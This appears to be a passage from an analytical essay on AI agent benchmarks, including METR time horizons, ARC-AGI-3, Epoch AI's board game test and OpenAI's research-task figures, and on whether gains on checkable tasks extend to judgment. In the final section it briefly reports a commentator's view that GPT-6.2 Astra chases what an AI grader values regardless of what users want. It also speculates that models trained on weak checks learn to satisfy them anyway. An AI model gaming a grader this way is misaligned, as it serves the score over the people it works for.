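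Astra at first did even better. According to Epoch AI, it got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card that lets a player avoid most of the difficulties of fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how powerful it could be, while the best human player had also exploited it. Astra explored the game well enough to find this strategy, but its perfect scores show little about whether it can manage fatigue. Epoch AI has since banned the card, and its published score for Astra comes from games without it.

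Models have also begun to learn from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing an agent that gets ten playthroughs with one that gets two, scoring each on the better of its last two. In July, the extra practice either made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, it helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one version of the experiment, and other frontier models two or three more. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to better note-taking, the skill that also limits models under ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness.

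The software affects these results too. Summarising the history after 250,000 tokens, instead of when the context was about 90% full, raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives. The same change lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points and hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol's. Using the same setting for every model can therefore unintentionally favour one over another.

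Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, criticised it for not bringing out the models' full ability to learn. The auditors found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, and suggested making the agents reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to know whether a model will do this without being told. ARC Prize leaves note-taking to the model in its Standard harness for the same reason.

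### Whether the weakness lasts and where it lies

In the spring and early summer of 2026, both benchmarks seemed to show that frontier models were poor at exploring and planning in unfamiliar settings. By the autumn, newer models had overcome much of this weakness, which is strong evidence against a permanent limit on control in closed games but weaker evidence about open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither those two models nor four others met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Even the board game test covers only the first five days of a 20-to-25-day campaign.

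The tests differ in how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the software. In July, Epoch AI let agents run code and tried two commercial coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, but found no significant gain on Earthborne Rangers. Those agents seem to have needed a better model. On ARC-AGI-3, replacing Sol with Astra under the Standard harness added 55 points, and giving Astra the adapter added another 37. These gains aren't separate measures of the model's and the software's contributions, because the adapter's effect depends on the model using it.

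The boundary between the model and the surrounding software also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will build the most general ideas from outside harnesses into their own models and services. This happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting ordinary models and became part of how o1 worked. Developers can now switch on compaction in OpenAI's service. As with tools, an employer who buys the whole system should therefore go by the higher score.

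The lower score still matters for work where the system can't preserve everything. A summary may omit a detail that becomes important weeks later, and an agent that hands a job to another company's model can't pass on its private reasoning. The next agent depends on the notes the first one wrote.

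## Do gains on long, checkable tasks carry over to work that needs judgment?

Most of the evidence that agents have improved at long tasks comes from tasks that a program can score, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3. If better planning and cognitive control made those tasks possible, they should also help with work that needs judgment, where no quick check exists. If agents get better at long tasks but still make poor judgments, something other than planning and control is limiting them.

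### How METR computes a time horizon

The usual yardstick for long tasks is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. METR computes it, usually for a success rate of 50%, in four steps:

1. People with relevant experience attempt a set of software and research tasks. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. If nobody has completed a task, the researchers estimate its length.
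2. The model attempts the same tasks, and a program scores the results.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One can write the curve as

success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. A model with a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 1 would complete 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 48-hour tasks. A horizon of 16 hours therefore doesn't mean that one can safely leave the model to do two days' work, since it fails at half of such tasks.

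METR (2026) published new estimates in January, based on 228 tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
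| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

In the January estimates, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024.

This is good evidence that planning and control have improved. A long task gives an agent more chances to lose its goal, and errors compound unless the agent repairs them. A model that moves from one-hour to twelve-hour tasks probably makes fewer mistakes per step or catches more of them. But tasks can also take people longer for other reasons, such as requiring specialist knowledge, and a newer model may succeed at them because it has that knowledge.

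Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The finding also suggests that the extra steps in a half-hour task cause models little trouble by themselves.

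### How far the estimates can be trusted

The horizons depend on which tasks METR chooses. When it revised its suite in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving too few failures to locate its limit.

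The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how quickly they double, but an error that grew with task length would. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, those tasks would look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this.

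In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether models will replace knowledge workers, partly because METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He also quotes METR on how its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score all of METR's tasks, which reduces the need for value judgments. None involves other agents, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Lee adds that in a real workplace the goal may change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good.

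Witkin goes too far in dismissing the whole measure, since a horizon that keeps doubling must reflect some real improvement. But more careful timing wouldn't answer his objection about realism, since tasks chosen because a program can score them will always leave out most of what people mean by judgment.

Other measures share this bias. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers have done the most reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on another measure, WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check.

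### METR's judgment tasks

METR tried to measure tasks that need judgment in a report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research. The new suite has much longer tasks than the old one, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgment than at coding.

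In one task that required judgment, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Yet METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These findings can both be true if the bar was lower than usefulness to METR, for example if a design only had to be workable.

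In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Unlike a long software project, this task doesn't require a model to pursue a goal for hours, use tools or recover from a bad command, because the argument is on the page. Being able to complete long tasks evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment, even of a short text. However, no program can check how good a philosophical argument is, so people have to set the standard, and a model that disagrees with them may have poor judgment or merely different taste.

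The rates of improvement on the two types of task are also hard to compare, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no doubling time, and nobody knows whether the next step up is larger or smaller. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same coverage, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

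### OpenAI's research tasks

Two days before METR's report, OpenAI published figures on what its agents do for its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed a task without human help:

| Estimated length for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate varied widely by type of work. The figures for technical questions and environments come from a Russian account of the same post, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

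| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing inference code, which runs finished models | 25% |

Agents did worst at writing inference code, even though tests can check much of what that code has to do. If the need for judgment were what made tasks hard, we would expect them to do best at it. The coding tasks may have depended on knowledge of a large private system that no public text describes, or they may have been longer. Monitoring training runs may also be easier than it sounds, because if nine out of ten runs are healthy, an agent that always reports a healthy run will be right 90% of the time.

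The mix of tasks may also have changed between March and October, because researchers give agents different work as the agents improve. Suppose agents do only monitoring and inference tasks, and succeed at 79% of the first and 25% of the second. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of their work, their overall success would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents didn't improve. It is just as possible that researchers who trust their agents more give them harder problems, which would hide some of the improvement. Comparing tasks of similar length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since two four-hour tasks can require very different abilities.

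OpenAI's researchers report that AI agents still fall short on judgment. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgment, planning experiments and producing reliable results, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct. iXBT reports that specialists credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Some specialists in the first stage of training had developed ideas with Codex, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than the models at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

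### Ramez Naam's case against the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures like these to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He estimates the length of real research tasks that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. His estimate is 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the length for OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

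Part of the gap comes from whose time is used to measure a task's length. METR's lengths reflect a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the system might finish up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gaps would be factors of about 3.3 and 4.1. Naam correctly points out that even this correction doesn't close the gap, but it would leave real work only seven or eight months behind the benchmarks, assuming the horizon doubles every four months.

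Failures unrelated to task length also lower an 80% horizon more than a 50% horizon. If 15% of requests at every length failed for a reason such as a missing password, the model with the 16-hour horizon would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall from four hours to one, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 16 hours to about 11. Naam tries to correct for such requests at OpenAI, and his conclusion depends on how well he identified them.

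OpenAI's figures suggest that the 50% and 80% horizons also grow at different rates. If we assume that typical tasks in the two groups would take a person 2.8 and 5.7 hours, we can fit METR's curve to the figures. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, especially for tasks much shorter than two hours, but the contrast fits Naam's finding. Agents seem to have become much better at long research tasks without a similar gain in reliability on short ones. One would expect this if some tasks of every length contained something that agents can't do.

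How much this matters depends on how an employer uses the agents. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to a researcher who can recognise and discard bad results. But someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs the higher standard, and there was little progress by that standard.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and METR published its report on 5 November. METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

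Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

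METR also found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power, experiments or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This finding doesn't show which ability the models lack. METR's view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in its final assessment. Outsiders can't check the assessment because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help competitors.

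The study doesn't refute Naam, because it measures something else. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify, and METR lists this as a reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. METR also gives reasons it might have underestimated it. One, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, is evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it.

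Faster research doesn't require agents with good judgment, either. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them and rarely made fully autonomous contributions. Suppose that 40% of the work on a new model consists of judgments that only people can make, and that agents make the other 60% go six times as fast. The total time falls to

0.40 + 0.60 / 6 = 0.50

of what it was, so progress doubles. Even infinitely fast agents could then make research only 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 times as fast. Under these assumptions, judgment becomes a tighter limit as agents improve at everything else, and a doubling is no sign that a tenfold increase will follow. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the share of work only people can do will keep shrinking. It might,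 either because models acquire judgment or because cheap experiments replace it. A laboratory that can afford to try every idea has less need to know in advance which one is best.

### What judgment might consist of

Poor judgment could be another failure of control. A model may know what makes an evaluation useful and still not apply that standard to its own design, just as models in CL-bench ignored rules they could list when asked. If so, making the model write out its criteria and check its work against them should produce better designs. Models that can complete longer tasks should generally have better judgment, since both would depend on the same ability.

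Some evidence suggests that gains on long, checkable tasks don't always carry over to work that needs judgment. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wants. This is one commentator's opinion, based partly on other users' reactions, and misreading a user could also be a failure of communication. But it fits METR's finding that models did badly on philosophical arguments, even though the task was short.

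A second possibility is that judgment is largely unwritten knowledge. METR's researchers know which evaluations they have already tried, which ones models can cheat on and which results would change a decision. A model that has never worked there may produce a sensible design that they have no use for. If so, access to METR's past projects and internal discussions would greatly improve the designs, and a capable outside researcher would also struggle without that access. Missing knowledge could also explain why agents did badly at writing inference code for OpenAI. It explains less about the philosophical arguments, unless experienced readers of philosophy have learned standards they seldom put into words.

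The third explanation is that training lacks feedback on judgment. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a reliable score, and choosing a research direction provides neither. If so, judgment should improve wherever developers can build a good enough check and remain poor elsewhere, even if models can complete much longer tasks. Where the check is bad, the model should learn to satisfy it anyway. For example, a model trained on another model's grades for open-ended work should learn to produce whatever that grader scores highly. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra does this, since it seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would value, whether or not the user wants it.

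An earlier METR experiment helps separate feedback from the other explanations, because the task required judgment but had a checkable result. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 documented steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, and that most of this time went into ideas that failed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to continue from a recent record. At the human rate, that sum would buy about 4%. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

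The models could time every attempt, so they had feedback as they worked, but they still fell behind people on the larger budget. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle but many weren't very original. The models' weaker results despite this feedback count against the simplest version of the feedback explanation, in which a model needs only a score to choose well. They don't count against the claim about training, because the models may never have had enough practice choosing between research ideas. The human estimate is also very uncertain, and people needed many failed ideas for each success, so their advantage may come as much from persistence as from judgment.

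A few changes to METR's design task could help distinguish the explanations. Researchers could ask one model to design evaluations with the original instructions, with a written list of criteria to check against, and with METR's records of past projects. Capable outsiders could do the same task with the same documents. If the model did much better with the list, that would suggest a failure of cognitive control. If both the model and the outsiders did much better with the records, that would suggest missing knowledge. If neither document helped the model but the outsiders did well, training with better feedback would be the more promising remedy.
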